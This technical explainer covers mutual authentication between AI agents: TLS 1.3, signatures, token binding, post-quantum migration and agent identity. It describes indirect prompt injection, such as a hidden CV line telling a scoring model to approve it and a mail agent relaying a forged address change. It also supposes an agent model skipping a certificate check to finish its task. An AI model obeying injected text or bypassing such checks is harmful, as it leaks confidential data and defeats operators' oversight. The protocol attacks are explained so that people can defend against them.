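# Mutual authentication between AI agents, and the risks of trusting agents by default

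## What does it take for one AI agent to trust another?

In mutual authentication, two AI agents each prove their identity to the other cryptographically before either hands over a task, a document or a password. Computers have done this for decades. It needs fresh attention with agents because companies now let their agents delegate work to agents that other companies built, and because a well-worded paragraph can change what an agent does, unlike conventional software.

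A company buying software from a supplier might have a buyer agent that must send a confidential draft contract to a reviewer agent at the company's law firm. The company also runs a mail agent, which reads and sorts incoming email, in the same process as the buyer agent. The mail agent may be a greater risk than the reviewer agent, even though the reviewer agent belongs to another firm and is reached over the internet, because the mail agent regularly reads text from strangers.

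### Agents, contexts and runtimes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are ordinary code for tasks such as reading a file or sending an email. The program works in a loop. It gives the model some text, and the model produces more. If the new text contains a request for a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and gives it all back to the model. In their survey of the field, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), Jing, Hu and colleagues observe that such systems now browse the web, edit stored data and coordinate with other agents over long stretches of work. An error can therefore delete a file or send a document, rather than just produce a bad paragraph as it would in a chatbot.

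A model's context is the text it is given, and its context window is the maximum amount of text that fits. The buyer agent's context might hold the developer's standing instructions, an employee's request, the draft contract and anything other agents have sent. The model can draw only on this text and what it learned in training. During authentication, code outside the model does the cryptographic checking, so the result reaches the model only if that code writes it into the context.

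An agent's runtime is the process, container (a walled-off compartment within an operating system) or machine where its code runs, including the memory, files and credentials there. The model often runs separately, on a provider's servers. Two agents can therefore use the same model without sharing a runtime, or use different models but run in the same process with access to the same files.

In a multi-agent pipeline, one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) uses a simple pipeline in which a user gives a task to agent A, A gives part of it to agent B, B gives a smaller part to agent C, and C calls a protected tool. By the time the tool runs, the request has passed through three contexts, and the user has dealt only with A.

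Two open standards carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how language models communicate with external systems (Anthropic, *What is Model Context Protocol?*), so the same kind of connection works for a database, a calendar or a file store. In July 2026, its maintainers reported on the Model Context Protocol blog that its main software kits were getting close to half a billion downloads a month. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets independent agents find each other, delegate tasks and return results, regardless of who built them. More than 150 organizations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). The buyer agent would fetch the draft from the company's document store over MCP and send it to the law firm over A2A.

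### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Developers label their own instructions, the user's request and the documents, and they train models to give weight to the labels. But the labels are also tokens in that sequence, and a model's tendency to respect them comes from training, which the right text can overcome.

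*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the difficulty by comparing language models with databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a form field, and the database runs it. Developers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never executes the input. A language model has no such separation because, as David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'".

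In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in a model's context so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text in something the system will read later. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model in a recruiter's CV-scoring tool to approve it. A message from a peer agent enters the context in the same way as that CV.

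David C, a technical director of a national security agency who is advising people on what to build, thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without them tricks into using them on the trickster's behalf. Programmers can fix bugs of this type one by one in ordinary software. In David C's view, language models are inherently prone to this confusion, so designers can only make attacks rarer and limit the damage. This is an expert judgement about today's models rather than a proven result.

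### Keys, signatures and certificates

Cryptography can verify that a message came from the party named as its sender, but it does not make models harder to confuse.

The tools for this start with a key pair, two very large numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The security of the whole arrangement rests on its being infeasible to work back from the public key to the private one. To sign a message $m$, the owner's software combines it with the private key and gets a short string, the signature $s$:

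$$s = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},\, m)$$

Anyone with the public key can then run $\text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}},\, m,\, s)$, which returns yes or no. If a single comma in the contract changes after signing, it returns no.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the federal standards for digital signatures. NIST's *Digital Signatures* states that a signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, from 2023, adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signer cannot easily deny it later. However, a valid signature shows only that somebody with the private key signed, so a thief who copies the key can produce signatures that pass every check. Signing also doesn't keep the information secret, so anyone who intercepts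 a signed contract can read it unless it is also encrypted. Large quantum computers would threaten the signature schemes in common use, and in August 2024 the US government approved two signature standards meant to withstand them.

A public key doesn't show who owns it. If a stranger sends the buyer agent a public key and claims it is the law firm's, the buyer agent's software can verify the stranger's signatures with that key, but this doesn't show that the key belongs to the law firm. A certificate ties a public key to a name and is signed by a third party, a certificate authority, whose own public key the buyer agent's software already holds. Certificates are public, so anyone can present a copy of the law firm's. The reviewer agent must therefore also prove that it holds the matching private key by signing fresh data during the handshake, the exchange of messages that two agents complete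 before the first task message.

Many agents carry much weaker credentials, such as API keys and bearer tokens. An API key is a secret string that a program presents with each request. In NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that an API key does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can make the same requests. The same is true of bearer tokens. Fisher and Galluzzo add that people often leave these strings unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that it has become common for individuals to give an agent their own login, after which the service may struggle to distinguish the agent from the person. They want agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates them.

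### Four questions inside one word

Suppose that the reviewer agent has a proper certificate and has shown that it holds the key. Can the buyer agent trust it now? The word "trust" runs together four questions:

1. Who sent this? (authentication)
2. What may the sender do? (authorization)
3. Did the message arrive unaltered? (integrity)
4. Is the message true, and is it safe to act on?

A handshake with mutual authentication lets each agent verify who is at the other end. The two sides also use it to agree on fresh keys, which protect the integrity of later messages by letting each side detect any change made in transit. It gives no protection beyond that, so if someone altered the draft on the company's disk an hour before the buyer agent sent it, these checks would not detect the change. In some handshakes, the two programs only agree on a version and a list of features, and neither proves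 who it is.

Someone must separately decide what an agent is authorized to do. The law firm's agent may be entitled to see this draft but none of the company's other contracts, and to comment on the draft but not accept terms. Basic questions behind such decisions are still unsettled, even though agents already handle contracts. NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) seeks public comment on what information an agent's identity must contain, whether that identity should be fixed or last only for a task, what would count as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue and revoke its keys.

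An authorization that was right in the morning can also be wrong by the afternoon. In the pipeline that Khan and Syed describe, suppose an attacker takes over agent A after A has delegated its task. B and C have done nothing wrong and their credentials are still valid, so a check that looks only at C lets the tool call through. Khan and Syed therefore distinguish the authority that agent $i$ received, $D_i$, from the part of it that the agent may exercise at time $t$, $E_i(t)$, and require that

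$$E_i(t) \subseteq D_i.$$

An alarm about one agent can reduce what the others on the affected branch are allowed to do, and no event can extend an agent's permissions beyond the original grant. Khan and Syed present the scheme as a design, illustrated with worked cases. It depends on some other system to detect the takeover and raise the alarm, which may well be the harder half of the problem. Whether or not this scheme is used, a valid credential is evidence of who an agent is but only weak evidence of what state it is in.

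A signature can't show whether a message is true and safe to act on. A correctly identified reviewer agent can misread a clause. It can also pass along an instruction that somebody hid in a document it was reading, and sign the result with the law firm's genuine key. The buyer agent can do little to check for these problems, because A2A treats the other agent as opaque. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the caller gets an agent card (the public file in which an agent describes its identity, skills, address and login requirements), a task number and the states the task passes through. The other agent's tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden, and a law firm would be unlikely to agree to reveal them. The buyer agent can verify who sent the advice, but has to decide what to do with it on other grounds.

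According to Jing and colleagues, many multi-agent failures start when a system treats what one agent sends another "as trusted reasoning by default". In a well-isolated system, they argue, a peer's message is a bounded contribution that the receiving agent weighs, and it cannot steer that agent.

### Zero trust

Network engineers faced a similar problem when companies put strong defences around the office network and gave people and machines inside it broad access. An attacker who got past the defences could then move freely from machine to machine. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST's guide to the alternative, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) assume that the attacker is already inside. Their rule is that "network location alone does not imply trust", so a request from inside the network has to meet the same requirements as one from outside. Every communication should be protected against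 alteration and include proof of its source. Access is granted for one session at a time, with the least privilege the task needs, and access to one resource does not bring access to another.

Rose and colleagues use an airport to illustrate the implicit trust they want to get rid of. Passengers go through a security checkpoint, and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted, at least to the level of the checkpoint. The boarding area is an implicit trust zone. Because the checkpoint cannot affect what happens beyond it, the zone should be made as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to whatever needs protecting.

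The guide covers work between partner organizations as well as within one, so it applies to the connection to the law firm. The process that the buyer agent shares with the mail agent is like a boarding area, because each agent passed whatever check the company made when it was installed, and nothing has examined what goes on between them since. Rose and colleagues wrote about networks and devices before language-model agents were widely used, so applying their rule to a shared process requires a small inference. Their definition also rules out trust based solely on physical location or on who owns the equipment, and the two reasons anyone would give for trusting the mail agent are "it runs on our machine" and "it is our own agent".

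### What can go wrong on each link

The obvious danger on the link between the buyer agent and the reviewer agent is an impostor. The buyer agent could look up the law firm's agent, find a convincing imitation at a similar address, and send a confidential draft to a stranger. Someone on the network path could also read the draft or change a figure in it. Authentication has to be mutual because, if the reviewer agent does not check who is calling, the supplier could pose as the buyer agent and ask for the firm's comments on the last version. A handshake protects against all of these attacks, provided that the certificates are sound and the private keys have stayed secret. It does not protect against a genuine reviewer agent that has read something malicious and sends back a harmful recommendation.

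The mail agent and the buyer agent usually don't perform a handshake, because there is no network connection between them. An attacker needs only an email address to send the mail agent a message containing an indirect prompt injection. Once the mail agent reads it, the attack can proceed in two ways. The first is through the prompt. The mail agent passes on a note that the law firm has moved to a new address, and the buyer agent acts on it because it came from a fellow agent. The second is through the runtime and doesn't require the buyer agent's cooperation. If the mail agent has a tool that reads files or runs code, that tool may be able to directly access the draft contract and the buyer agent's private key.

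David C cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. By this rule, the mail agent should have no more power than a random person who knows the company's email address, but in the shared process it may have nearly as much as the buyer agent.

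The damage might not look like an attack, either. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication reporting on joint guidance from government agencies, describes compromised agents with excessive permissions that modify contracts or leak sensitive data while appearing legitimate in the audit logs. An attacker who obtained the buyer agent's private key through the mail agent could also open a new connection to the law firm as the buyer agent. The reviewer agent would find both the certificate and the fresh signature valid.

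## How do two agents prove their identities before any data moves?

Suppose the buyer agent and the reviewer agent have never exchanged a message, and anyone on the network between them can read, change or drop what they send. Before the draft contract is sent, the handshake has to give them a secret key that nobody else has and proof of each other's identity. Cryptographers have separate tools for these two jobs, and some well-known protocols failed because their designers combined the tools badly.

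### Agreeing on a secret in public

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two parties to agree on a secret over a line that anyone can listen to. Both sides use the same two public numbers, a prime $p$ and a base $g$. Each side picks a secret exponent, raises $g$ to it, and sends the remainder after dividing by $p$.

Take $p = 23$ and $g = 5$. The buyer agent picks the secret 6 and the reviewer agent picks 15:

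$$5^{6} \bmod 23 = 8, \qquad 5^{15} \bmod 23 = 19.$$

They send each other 8 and 19. Each then raises the number it received to its own secret:

$$19^{6} \bmod 23 = 2, \qquad 8^{15} \bmod 23 = 2.$$

Both arrive at 2 because both have computed $5^{6 \times 15}$ by different routes. An eavesdropper has 23, 5, 8 and 19, and needs one of the exponents to compute the 2. With numbers this small, trying every exponent takes a moment. With a well-chosen prime of 2,048 bits (more than 600 digits), nobody has published a way to find the exponent in useful time on an ordinary computer. Most current handshakes use the same method with points on an elliptic curve, where much shorter numbers are thought to give similar protection.

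Both sides should pick new exponents for every connection and delete them afterwards. Then a thief who later copies the law firm's long-term private key still can't decrypt traffic recorded earlier. This property is called forward secrecy.

Diffie-Hellman on its own protects against an eavesdropper but not against someone who can change messages, because nothing about the numbers 8 and 19 shows who sent them. Suppose an attacker on the path between the agents picks the secret 13, computes $5^{13} \bmod 23 = 21$, and sends 21 to each agent in place of the other's number. The buyer agent computes $21^{6} \bmod 23 = 18$, and the reviewer agent computes $21^{15} \bmod 23 = 7$. The attacker can compute both keys, since $8^{13} \bmod 23 = 18$ and $19^{13} \bmod 23 = 7$. The attacker then decrypts each message from the buyer agent with 18, reads it, changes a price if that is useful, and encrypts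 it again with 7. Both agents have a working encrypted connection, but neither has any sign that it is with the attacker.

### What the signatures have to cover

The obvious fix is for each agent to sign its number and send its certificate with it. The attacker can't sign 21 as the law firm, so the substitution fails.

But a signature over the number 19 alone stays valid forever. If an attacker ever learned the exponent 15, perhaps from a crash report, they could resend the old signed 19 next year and impersonate the law firm. To prevent this replay, the reviewer agent must also sign a nonce, a string of random bytes that the buyer agent has just generated. An old signature fails the check because it covers a different nonce.

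The signature should also cover the lists of algorithms that the two agents offered. Otherwise an attacker can delete the strong options so that the agents settle on a weak one. David Adrian and colleagues did this to older versions of the web's encryption in 2015, in an attack they named Logjam. The server's signature in those versions did not cover the choice of algorithm, so the researchers could downgrade vulnerable connections to 512-bit primes. After a week of computation on one such prime, they could break each connection that used it in about a minute.

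Names are easier to forget than algorithms, and the standard example of forgetting one comes from a protocol with only three core messages.

### Lowe's attack

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published their public-key protocol in 1978. It uses public-key encryption instead of signatures: $\{X\}_{K_B}$ means $X$ encrypted with $B$'s public key, so that only $B$ can read it. Let $A$ be the buyer agent and $B$ the reviewer agent, with nonces $N_A$ and $N_B$. Once they have each other's public keys, they exchange three messages:

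1. $A \to B:\ \{N_A, A\}_{K_B}$
2. $B \to A:\ \{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$
3. $A \to B:\ \{N_B\}_{K_B}$

The reasoning behind the exchange seems sound. Only the reviewer agent can open message 1, so whoever returns $N_A$ must be the reviewer agent. Likewise, whoever returns $N_B$ must be the buyer agent, because only the buyer agent can open message 2.

Seventeen years later, Gavin Lowe published an attack that requires a dishonest participant that has its own valid key and that $A$ contacts willingly. The supplier's agent, $S$, fits this role well because the buyer agent has ordinary business with it.

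1. $A \to S:\ \{N_A, A\}_{K_S}$. The buyer agent opens an honest session with the supplier's agent.
2. $S \to B:\ \{N_A, A\}_{K_B}$. The supplier's agent encrypts the same content for the law firm and poses as the buyer agent.
3. $B \to S:\ \{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$. The reviewer agent answers the supposed buyer agent. The supplier's agent can't open this reply.
4. $S \to A:\ \{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$. The supplier's agent forwards the reply unchanged.
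5. $A \to S:\ \{N_B\}_{K_S}$. The buyer agent finds its own nonce inside, as it expected, and returns the other one.
6. $S \to B:\ \{N_B\}_{K_B}$. The supplier's agent now has $N_B$ and completes the login.

The reviewer agent has completed the protocol correctly and concludes that it is talking to the buyer agent. If it then treats the nonces as shared secrets, the supplier can ask for the firm's comments on the draft and read them. The supplier didn't have to break any encryption or steal a key, because the buyer agent decrypted the message the supplier couldn't read as a normal part of logging in somewhere else.

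Lowe's repair adds the responder's name to the second message of the protocol:

$$B \to A:\ \{B, N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$$

The buyer agent is in a session with the supplier, so it now stops when it opens the reply and finds the law firm's name. The supplier's agent can't open the message to change the name, and it can't write a new message without $N_B$. In 1996 Lowe checked the repaired protocol with a program that searches all possible runs of a small system. The search found no attack, and Lowe proved that the same holds for systems of any size.

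An agent that deals with other companies' agents all day should expect some of them to act dishonestly even though their keys are valid. Dishonest insiders may have seemed a remote worry on a research network in 1978.

### TLS 1.3 with certificates on both sides

Agents rarely need a new protocol to prove their identities, because they can use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" web addresses. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, defined TLS 1.3 in 2018 in RFC 8446. On an ordinary website only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the server also requests one from the client. The client is the agent that opens the connection, in this case the buyer agent.

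| Message | Sender | Contents | What the receiver has established |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClientHello | Buyer agent | 32 random bytes, a fresh Diffie-Hellman value, the algorithms it accepts, usually the host name it wants | Nothing about the sender |
| ServerHello | Reviewer agent | 32 random bytes, its own Diffie-Hellman value, the chosen algorithms | A shared key with somebody |
| EncryptedExtensions, CertificateRequest | Reviewer agent | Further settings and a request for the client's certificate | Still only a shared key |
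| Certificate | Reviewer agent | The law firm's certificate and those of its issuers | A claimed name, which anyone could copy |
| CertificateVerify | Reviewer agent | A signature over a hash of all messages so far | The law firm's key signed this exchange |
| Finished | Reviewer agent | A checksum over all messages so far, made with a key from the Diffie-Hellman secret | **The reviewer agent's identity, and an unaltered exchange** |
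| Certificate, CertificateVerify | Buyer agent | Its certificate, then a signature over a hash of everything before it | The buyer agent's key signed this exchange |
| Finished | Buyer agent | The matching checksum | **The buyer agent's identity, and an unaltered exchange** |

Encryption starts immediately after the ServerHello, so a listener doesn't see either certificate. The buyer agent sends its own certificate only after it has checked the law firm's, so an impostor who fails the check never learns who tried to connect.

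The attacker who swapped in 21 fails at CertificateVerify. The reviewer agent signs a hash of the messages it saw, and the buyer agent checks that signature against a hash of the messages it saw itself. The hashes differ because the two agents saw different Diffie-Hellman values. Lowe's relay fails for a similar reason. If the buyer agent connects to the supplier, it signs a conversation that contains the supplier's certificate, and the reviewer agent would reject that signature because its own certificate should be there. Each signature also covers a fixed label, one for servers and another for clients, so an attacker can't reuse an agent's server signature as a client signature. This helps because agents often play both roles with the same key.

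In 2014 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues published the triple handshake attack on older versions of TLS. If a client logged in to a malicious server with a certificate, that server could then log in to a different server as the client. The attack closely resembles Lowe's, and it worked on a protocol that experts had studied for nearly twenty years. TLS 1.3 prevents it by deriving its keys from the whole record of the handshake.

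RFC 8446 lets a server continue the handshake and treat the client as unauthenticated if the client answers its certificate request with an empty certificate message or a certificate the server doesn't accept. Many software libraries therefore have one setting that requests a certificate and another that requires one, and only the second gives mutual authentication. After sending its Finished message, the buyer agent also can't tell from TLS alone whether the reviewer agent accepted its certificate, so the application has to report that.

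A connection may end before it reaches the agent, because companies often place a gateway in front of their servers that completes the TLS handshake and forwards the request inside. King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026), in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, recommend that such gateways support mutual authentication on both sides. Their document is an individual proposal to the IETF that expired in September 2026, not a standard. Even where companies follow it, the buyer agent authenticates only the law firm's gateway and has to rely on that gateway to authenticate the agent behind it. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose signing each message as well as securing each connection, so that the final recipient can check the content after it has passed through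 several intermediaries.

### Data that moves too early

A full TLS 1.3 handshake takes one round trip before the client can send application data. Engineers added a 0-RTT mode to save that round trip, but it breaks the rule that no data moves before verification.

After a successful connection, the server can give the client a ticket linked to a secret that both sides keep. For up to seven days, a returning client and the server can use that secret in place of certificates. TLS 1.3 also lets the client encrypt application data with a key derived only from that secret and send it with its first message. This is called early data, or 0-RTT (zero round-trip time) data.

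When the buyer agent sends early data, the reviewer agent has not yet contributed anything new to the connection, so nothing ties the data to that connection. An attacker who records the data can't read it but can send it again, and the reviewer agent may well accept it twice. Repeating a request for a public page is harmless, but repeating an instruction to place an order could give the company two orders. RFC 8446 describes ways for servers to reject duplicates, such as accepting each ticket once, but these are hard to enforce across many servers in different places. Early data also lacks forward secrecy, so someone who steals the key that protects the law firm's tickets can decrypt any draft contract the buyer agent sent as early data.

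The server can also send data too early. In the table above, the reviewer agent finishes its handshake messages a full round trip before it sees the buyer agent's certificate, and TLS 1.3 allows it to send application data in that interval. A developer might use this to deliver a greeting or a list of pending tasks sooner, but anyone could be receiving it. The client might even be a machine replaying an old ClientHello, although it couldn't decrypt the answer.

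With safe settings, the buyer agent sends no early data, and the reviewer agent sends nothing until it has checked the buyer agent's Finished message. Resuming an earlier session is a milder problem. It skips certificates and carries over the identity from the first connection. If the company withdrew the buyer agent's certificate on Tuesday, a session ticket issued on Monday could still work on Friday unless the reviewer agent's software checks the certificate's status again.

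### Why a token is weaker than a handshake

Many services use TLS to authenticate only the server, then have the client send a bearer token over the encrypted connection. Budzyn and colleagues object that this leaves the caller anonymous at the connection level and that the token "can be stolen and replayed". They therefore want agents to use mutual TLS, so that the receiving agent verifies the sender before processing any content.

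Theft is the simpler case, because a bearer token, like an API key, works for anyone who copies it.

In a relay, the attacker tricks the buyer agent into presenting its token to the wrong server, perhaps by giving it a false address for the law firm. That server has a valid certificate for its own name, so the TLS handshake succeeds. The server then forwards the token to the real law firm and logs in as the buyer agent. This is Lowe's attack with a token in place of the nonces. Issuers can limit the damage by naming the intended service in each token. The law firm's server will then refuse a token meant for the supplier, but it will still accept one meant for the law firm, whoever presents it.

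The remedy is to tie the token to a private key that the client never sends. RFC 8705, from 2020, does this with mutual TLS. The service that issues the token writes a hash of the client's certificate into it. When the buyer agent presents the token, the reviewer agent's software hashes the certificate from the current TLS connection and compares the two. A thief can present the token and a copy of the certificate, but can't produce the CertificateVerify signature without the private key.

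Mutual TLS is sometimes impractical, often because a gateway ends the connection. RFC 9449, from 2023, moves the proof into the request. The token contains a hash of the client's public key, and the client attaches a signed statement to every request. The statement covers the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. If the buyer agent sends one to the wrong server, that server can't use it at the law firm, because the address doesn't match. A copied statement could still work at the right address for a short time, so the receiving server should remember the unique numbers it has seen or supply a nonce. The signature doesn't cover the body of the request, so someone who can alter the request behind the gateway could change the contract terms without invalidating the signed statement.

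Channel binding is another defence. During login, the client signs a value that both ends of a TLS connection can compute from that connection's keys. A relay has a separate connection to each victim, and each connection has a different value, so a signature from one fails on the other. All these methods assume the private key has stayed private, but a program that shares the buyer agent's runtime may be able to read it.

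### What the news of December 2026 changes

Diffie-Hellman and signatures are secure only as long as nobody can solve certain mathematical problems quickly. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the affected algorithms can't be patched and will have to be replaced. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. They also say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

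US officials had referred to the discoveries on 2 December. The NSA, which protects US national security systems, urged the operators of those systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In a joint statement, the NSA, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) said the advances were not "an immediate and widespread threat".

Cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These include P-256 and the family behind X25519 and Ed25519, which secure a large part of all web connections and logins. His evidence is indirect. The NSA told operators to look for those curves in particular, left the older RSA method off the list, and named RSA with 3,072-bit keys and the larger curve P-384 as stopgaps.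 Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none of them had approval for national security systems anyway. The NSA may therefore have simply listed algorithms that were already unapproved.

The day after the advisory, experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies' announcement two days later confirmed real weaknesses, though far less serious than "cracked" implies. Google's plans for Chrome also fit Valsorda's reading. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), on 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys, which is very short notice for such a change. Valsorda's inference is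 probably right, and people running agents have good reason to plan as if it were.

The key exchange and the signatures need replacing for different reasons, and the key exchange comes first. Anyone who records a handshake today and can later work out the secret exponent from the public value gets the session key and can read everything that followed, however good the certificates were. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and a draft contract can stay sensitive for years. The widely available replacement is a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768, which Google recommends to website operators. In its new component, ML-KEM, one side sends a fresh public key, and the other uses it to protect a random secret that it sends back. The two sides mix this secret with one from an ordinary elliptic-curve exchange, so an attacker has to break both methods.

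A forged signature is useful only during a handshake, so recordings don't help an attacker. But an attacker who could forge a certificate authority's signature could immediately impersonate any agent that relies on that authority. As Valsorda notes, authentication is secure only once the checking side no longer accepts any vulnerable authority, because the attacker can choose whose signature to forge. Installing new certificates while still accepting vulnerable authorities therefore doesn't prevent impersonation.

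Post-quantum signatures are also large. Budzyn and colleagues give 2,420 to 4,627 bytes for ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. A server with one intermediate authority typically sends three signatures in a handshake, so the signature data alone grows from 192 bytes to between about 7,000 and 14,000. In mutual TLS, the client sends a similar amount back. The upper figure is close to what a sender can usually transmit on a new internet connection before waiting for an acknowledgement, so some handshakes will need extra round trips. Computing time is less of a concern, since ML-DSA signatures are faster to check than elliptic-curve ones.

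There is some doubt about the replacements too. Anthropic had published separate results that week on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run, although it had found no practical break. NIST (2026) assessed the results and announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. It asked organizations to accelerate their migration aggressively, starting with critical systems, and said existing projections urgently needed re-evaluation because AI now provides much stronger tools for analysis. NIST's own plan for the change, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), had come out six weeks earlier.

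Britain's NCSC called for urgent action in line with its existing timelines. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* gives 1 January 2031 as the target for the highest-priority work. Otto reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, recommended post-quantum settings for TLS and a measured approach for most users. Press accounts of the US federal deadline disagree. Otto reports that the whole transition is due by 2030, while Matishak and Martin report 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures on the most important systems, with 2035 for the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, and that date may be more telling because the companies know what they found.

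Agents could easily miss this migration. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) explains that Chrome's rule covers only public certificate authorities, not the private ones that organizations run for themselves. About a quarter of unexpired web certificates come from authorities with P-256 keys, and nearly all of those certificates will expire and be replaced before the deadline. The rule doesn't apply to a company that issues its own certificates to its agents, and those agents don't connect through Chrome anyway, so the company has to find the old keys itself, including those that sign its tokens.

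### The whole exchange, with its failures

The buyer agent's code first looks up the law firm's address and expected name in the company's supplier records. If it took them from a message instead, the rest of the handshake could succeed with an impostor.

1. **The buyer agent opens the connection.** It offers TLS 1.3 with the hybrid key exchange and sends no early data. If the other side supports only something older, the buyer agent's code closes the connection and doesn't try again with weaker settings.

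2. **The reviewer agent answers** with its own random bytes and key-exchange value, a request for a certificate, the law firm's certificate, the signature and the checksum. The buyer agent's code checks that an authority it accepts issued the certificate, that the certificate is still valid, that the name is the expected one, and that the signature and checksum match this exchange. If any check fails, it sends an alert and hangs up. All it has given away by then is its opening message, which may include the host name it wanted.

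3. **The buyer agent proves its own identity** with its certificate, signature and checksum. The reviewer agent's code makes the same checks and looks up the name in the law firm's list of clients. If the certificate is missing or wrong, it closes the connection. It has sent no comments or task lists, so a supplier posing as the buyer agent leaves with nothing beyond the law firm's certificate.

4. **The reviewer agent confirms** which client it has authenticated. The buyer agent compares this with its own name and only then sends the draft, along with a token that works only with its certificate. If the token and certificate don't match, the reviewer agent rejects the request, and its code should discard the draft before the model reads it.

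Code outside the model should make all these decisions. Suppose the buyer agent's connection tool returns a certificate error to the model and offers an option to skip the check. The model might well use that option to finish its task, much as people click through browser warnings. It is safer for the tool to omit the option and pass the failure to an employee. Many failures will be innocent, because people forget to renew certificates. The employee can check by phoning the law firm on a number already on file, rather than relying on an email that explains the problem and attaches a new certificate, since an impostor would send the same email.

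## What does an agent's credential certify, and who vouches for it?

A completed handshake shows the buyer agent that the other side holds the private key for a particular certificate. How much this tells the buyer agent depends on what the signer tied to the key and how carefully they checked it before signing. For an ordinary web certificate, the certificate authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain. It asks the applicant to put a random string on the website or in the domain's records, and if the string appears, it signs a certificate for that domain name. The law firm's certificate therefore shows that the key belongs to whoever controls the firm's domain. The authority never checked the reviewer agent and doesn't know that it exists.

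The buyer agent may not get even that from a public authority, because it needs a certificate that authenticates it as the client. Let's Encrypt, the largest public authority, announced in 2025 that it would phase out certificates for client authentication during 2026. Companies that want mutual TLS between agents mostly have to run their own authority or accept a partner's, so they have to decide what the certificates should identify.

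### Model, code, instance, operator or user

Suppose the reviewer agent returns a clause that is far too generous to the supplier. The company's lawyers might want to know which language model wrote it, which version of the agent's code called the model, which of forty running copies handled the task, which firm operated that copy, and whose request it was carrying out. Thousands of unrelated agents can use the same model, so the model's name does little to identify the agent, and a running copy might exist for only ninety seconds.

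What a credential should name depends on how the name will be used. If an attacker takes over one copy of the agent, the law firm needs to cut off that copy and leave the other thirty-nine working. If a release has a bug, the firm needs to find every copy running it. A dispute over the contract is with the operator, whichever copy did the work.

Engineers who write identity standards have often blurred the distinction between a piece of software and one running instance of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, recounts a discussion at the IETF's November meeting about OAuth, the standard behind most access tokens. OAuth's client identifiers leave it unclear which of the two they name. That mattered less when an application was a website with one owner. An agent can start a subagent halfway through a task, and the service receiving the subagent's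 requests then has to decide whether it is the same client.

King and colleagues propose that an identifier must single out one agent instance. It should stay the same when the agent's keys change, and it should be traceable to an accountable operator. When the agent acts for someone, its credentials must name both of them, so that a rule can take the form "agent X acting for user Y may open file Z". That would fix the problem of agents borrowing an employee's login. In its February concept paper, NIST left open what an agent's identity should be tied to, asking whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organizations, and how anyone would enforce that. South (2025) had already listed agent-centric identity among the complex long-term questions in access management.

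### Workload certificates inside one company

A program that has just started has no secret with which to prove who it is, and a password in its configuration file would be easy to steal. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for naming workloads, meaning running programs, gets around this by relying on the operating system. In SPIRE, its main open-source implementation, the buyer agent would get a certificate like this:

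1. A helper process on the machine proves to the company's identity server which machine it is on, for instance with a document that the cloud provider signed.
2. The buyer agent starts and asks the helper for an identity over a local connection. It sends no password.
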